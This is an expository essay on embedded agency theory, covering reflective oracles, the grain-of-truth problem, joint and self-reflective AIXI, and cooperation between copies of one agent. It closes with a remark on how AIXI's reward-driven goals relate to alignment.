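Small classes of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round between cooperating and defecting. Each gets more in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such class contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Someone who expects the other player to defect first in round 10 does best by defecting from round 9, which is also a strategy in the class. The same is true of the best reply to any mixture of beliefs about the class. But if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, some best replies fall outside the class. For years the literature contained small examples like this and several proofs that particular combinations of desirable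 properties were impossible.

### How a reflective oracle works

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A question to the oracle O consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The program may toss coins, and it may put questions to the same oracle. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the probability that T outputs 1 when it runs with this oracle. The oracle is reflective if

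$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

In all other cases the oracle may answer as it likes, including at random.

The oracle avoids the usual paradoxes because it can answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither condition on the oracle's answer applies.

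The same thing happens between two agents. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Ann's program queries the oracle on whether Bob's will show heads with probability greater than one half, and copies the predicted side. Bob's program makes the same query about Ann's and shows the opposite side. If Bob were more likely to show heads, the oracle would have to answer yes to Ann's query, and she would certainly show heads. It would then have to answer yes to Bob's query, and he would certainly show tails, a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if Bob were more likely to show tails. Bob must therefore show heads exactly half the time, so the oracle must answer his query at random. It can do this only if Ann also shows heads exactly half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium. Neither program tosses a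 coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

The oracle also closes the leak in the universal prior. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5, and its answer can switch anywhere in between. A program can find the switch by starting at p = 0.5 and halving the interval after each answer. If the switch is at 0.4, the oracle has in effect assigned the missing 20%, giving 1 a probability of 0.4 and 0 a probability of 0.6.

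### The 2016 solution

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the programs that can consult one fixed reflective oracle. The prior may weight each program by its length, as Solomonoff's prior does. Two further steps put the agent among its own hypotheses.

The mixture of all the hypotheses is itself a program with access to the oracle, once the oracle has filled in the missing probability, so it belongs to the class that it mixes. Acting optimally with respect to the mixture also takes only a program and the oracle. Let V(α) and V(β) be the values of two possible actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

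$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent chooses α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer either way, but then either action is optimal. The agent therefore never has to detect a tie, which was one of the reasons why AIXI's choices are so hard to compute.

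So each agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain several of these agents. Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and gives provisional answers to the first k, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that the answers don't contradict what the programs do, then moves on to k + 1. If no extension of the current answers passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier one. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles, although we can't tell when. With this oracle, the agent's choices are limit-computable too. Nobody has shown this for AIXI's exact choices, so the extended agent is easier to approximate than the original.

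In 2025, Leike and Taylor, with Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, reported in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper had not correctly formulated and proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper had concentrated on players who don't know the game and don't act as pure Bayesians. The 2025 paper supplies the missing case, in which Bayesian players who know a repeated game converge to approximate Nash equilibrium. It also extends reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs.

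### When the agents don't know the game

A grain of truth does not guarantee that players reach an equilibrium if they must also learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies and the dogmatic priors from the previous section. Ann repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever and Bob always shows heads, so Ann wins two of every three rounds and Bob wins the other. Ann could win every round by always showing heads, and Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of Ann's pattern. But each player's dogmatic prior favours their current plan, so neither tries anything else. Both learn to accurately predict what happens, yet they never reach an equilibrium.

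Thompson sampling avoids this by having the agent act on hypotheses it doesn't fully believe. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all players do this, then for any computable game and any margin ε, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best possible reply converges to 1. These strategies are limit-computable.

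This result doesn't remove the problem of traps, because the definition compares a strategy with the best one available from the present situation onwards. In Kosoy's example with two environments, no action can help an agent that has already made the wrong choice, so whatever it does afterwards counts as a best reply and the agent still satisfies the theorem.

### Must all agents share one oracle?

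In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and that the solution requires every agent to use the same one. In effect, a central designer must have made the agents compatible.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and the drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each driver's program asks an oracle whether the other driver will probably keep left, then keeps left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. An oracle that answers yes to both programs is reflective, because both drivers then keep left. An oracle that answers no to both is also reflective, because both then keep right. If one driver has the first oracle and the other has the second, they crash, because each oracle is correct only about what the other driver's program would do with that same oracle.

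Wyeth and colleagues prove a lemma that answers part of the objection. Every computable source of data has a single program that represents it correctly whichever reflective oracle is in use. So the driver who keeps left still has the hypothesis that the other car always keeps right, and she will learn it if they meet often enough. But the lemma covers only computable behaviour. A strategy that depends on another oracle in a more complicated way may lie outside her hypotheses, in which case her guarantees no longer hold.

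Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model for agents reasoning about others no more intelligent than themselves. For games between copies of one agent, he suggests choosing a special "cooperative" oracle, which could lead to better outcomes but relies even more on the common design that Kosoy objects to. In her approach, a hypothesis can leave the other agent's behaviour partly unspecified, so the agents need nothing in common, but the guarantees cover only the worst case.

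### A universal prior over actions and observations

The simplest way to put an agent in its own world model is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including actions. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter studied it under the name joint AIXI.

In AIXI, the environment programs receive the actions as inputs, so an action gives the agent no evidence about which program is true. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis also predicts the actions, so the agent learns about the world from its own behaviour. Suppose one hypothesis predicted each of the agent's last ten actions with certainty, while another gave each a probability of one half. If both predicted the observations equally well, the first hypothesis's weight relative to the second's would grow by a factor of about 1,000.

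Wyeth and Hutter test the joint prior on a very simple environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint prior gives to the actual rewards tends to zero:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} M(e_i \mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{i-1}e_{i-1}\,a_i) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Here $a_i$ is the action at step i and $e_i$ is the reward, which is equal to it.

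The proof reuses the sequence that Lattimore and colleagues constructed, in which every even bit repeats the one before, yet M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. If we read the odd bits as actions and the even bits as rewards, this is a history of the copying environment. M's probability for the correct reward is below some constant less than 1 infinitely often, and each time this happens, the product is multiplied by at most that constant. If the constant were 0.9, a hundred such factors would bring the product below 0.00003.

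AIXI's prior gives a fixed positive weight to the copying environment, which predicts every reward with certainty. The probability of the same rewards under AIXI's prior therefore never falls below that weight, up to a constant. So the joint prior doesn't dominate AIXI's prior, and the usual proof that the joint prior's predictions converge doesn't apply.

The joint prior learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, if we rescale it in the way that repairs M. The question is still open for environments that involve chance.

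The negative theorem is about the worst possible sequence of actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose such a sequence, so the theorem doesn't prove that joint AIXI behaves badly. Wyeth's first attempt to formalize the failure of AIXI as part of its world was therefore inconclusive, but it showed that the obvious extension has technical difficulties. Wyeth later conceded that MIRI "had a point about this one".

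### An agent that predicts its own mistakes

With a reflective oracle, a prior over whole histories works much better. The agent's actions come from a program with access to the oracle, so the hypotheses include a source for the true history, and the standard convergence theorem applies. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls this agent self-reflective AIXI. It plans only one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest expected total reward given its predictions of its own later actions.

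Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear accident. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer, making it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to avoid these rooms, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. After each failure, it would go back in with a plan to behave properly this time. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its future actions from its past ones, so it can learn that entering these rooms leads to bad behaviour.

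He prefers this to Soares's Heating Up game. He argues that an approximation to AIXI that controls which computations its hardware runs would learn from experience that some of them produce heat. He considers the game unfair if the approximation doesn't control them. Radiation that changes an agent's actions exposes a fault in AIXI itself, because no amount of experience makes AIXI treat its own future choices as uncertain.

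Predicting one's own actions has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an agent on an island that is an excellent swimmer and would like to reach another island. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent believes there is only a 40% chance that it will swim once it is in the water, jumping in is worth 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned the whole sequence would jump in and swim, but it would also walk back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

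He tried to prove that if the agent gives a high enough probability to the true environment together with its own decision rule, its choices are close to optimal. He later marked the proof as broken, because it can underestimate the value of actions that the agent doesn't take. He now doubts that the theorem is true as stated, though a cooperative oracle might repair it. So self-reflective AIXI has good guarantees for its predictions but no comparable guarantee for its decisions.

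It does avoid one form of the five-and-ten problem. The prior gives positive probability to every finite history, so the agent never has to divide by zero when it considers an action it is almost sure not to take. It is unclear what the agent believes about such an action once learning has driven the action's probability close to zero.

### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a Google team that includes Hutter, developed the same idea independently and applied it to game theory. Its agents hold beliefs about universes, which are complete descriptions of an agent and its surroundings, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's action can then be evidence about what others will do.

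Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI. Each copy scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and a lone cooperator scores 0. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, and defecting gives a higher score whatever the other copy does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. If the copies make the same choice with probability q, then cooperating has an expected score of 3q and defecting has an expected score of q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better if q is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. For exact copies, q is close to 1, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating.

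Earlier proposals for such cooperation, including FairBot, let agents read each other's code. The Google team instead derives the connection between agents from the universal prior. Suppose one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two unrelated agents of the same complexity takes about 2,000. The prior therefore gives far more weight to the universe with the copies. The team proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may contain other agents.

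They also define two new kinds of equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given the true similarities between the agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. They prove that their agents' policies converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe. Reflective oracles again provide a class of hypotheses that meets this condition and still contains every computable universe.

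The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose two agents have defected against each other for a long time, and each predicts the other's defection perfectly. Each may also believe that the other would still defect if it cooperated, and given that belief, defecting is its best choice. Even if the belief is false, nothing they observe contradicts it. The theorem covers only predictions about the history that actually occurs, so it doesn't ensure that the agents have correct beliefs about what would happen if they cooperated.

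Evidential reasoning is also an assumption. The Google team argues that such reasoning is rational for an agent that is part of its universe, but a defender of causal decision theory could accept the same predictions and still defect. In a discussion of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, one reader described the theory as a rigorous evidential decision theory for agents inside their world. The Reflective Universal Inductor, from the same work, may bring two of the research programs closer together. Wyeth considers it halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction.

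### Which gaps are closed?

| Gap in AIXI | What the extensions provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Equally powerful agents lie outside its hypotheses | Hypotheses that include them | Closed if all agents share an oracle |
| Its own actions lie outside its hypotheses | Accurate predictions of its own actions | Closed for prediction, open for decisions |
| It can't recover from traps | Near-optimal behaviour from wherever the agent ends up | Restated |
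| It depends on the universal machine | The same dependence, and a further one on the oracle | Restated |
| It has unlimited computing power | An algorithm that converges at an unknown speed | Open |
| Its hypotheses need bridge rules | Hypotheses that still describe one agent's history | Open |
| It cares only about observed rewards | Rewards that still arrive with the observations | Open |

Self-reflective AIXI still needs bridge rules because each hypothesis has to produce one agent's sequence of actions and observations. The joint prior adds the actions to that sequence, but it doesn't measure simplicity from the neutral viewpoint that Kosoy wants, so malign hypotheses may still gain an advantage from bridge rules. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this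 model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power, one of the problems on the list. He credits Abram Demski with persuading him that an agent like AIXI never needs a scratchpad or a calculator, so the theory doesn't cover when to use one. He had considered an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but concluded that the unlimited part was too powerful for the combination to teach us much. He finds infra-Bayesianism increasingly promising for this problem because its goal is to invent algorithms with provably good properties. He still thinks approximations to AIXI may be worth studying.

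He asks instead how an agent with unlimited computing power should act inside its world, and admits that this may not be a well-defined question. Any agent inside a universe with limited computation is itself limited. We could imagine raising both limits without end, but the result might depend on how fast the agent's computing power grows relative to its environment's.

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the part of Demski and Garrabrant's work about agents smaller than their worlds, expects any serious treatment of embeddedness to make theories like AIXI irrelevant or useless. The results with reflective oracles count against the strongest version of this claim, since a Bayesian agent with a universal prior can consistently reason about a world that contains itself and its equals. But these results don't address limited resources, and Wyeth's concession suggests the commenter may be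 right on that point.

For alignment, AIXI's missing goals may matter more than its missing limits. A commenter on *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI*, another post in Wyeth's sequence, calls the reward system AIXI's biggest problem and argues that an AI should care about the future only through what people now would want it to do, whereas AIXI cares about future rewards directly. None of the extensions changes this, because a reflective oracle affects what an agent can predict, not what it wants. Wyeth's next step would be to model a person and an AI as two idealized agents of equal power, where the AI has to learn the person's goals by interacting with them. Reflective oracles make it possible to state that problem exactly, but only for an AI no more capable than the person it serves.
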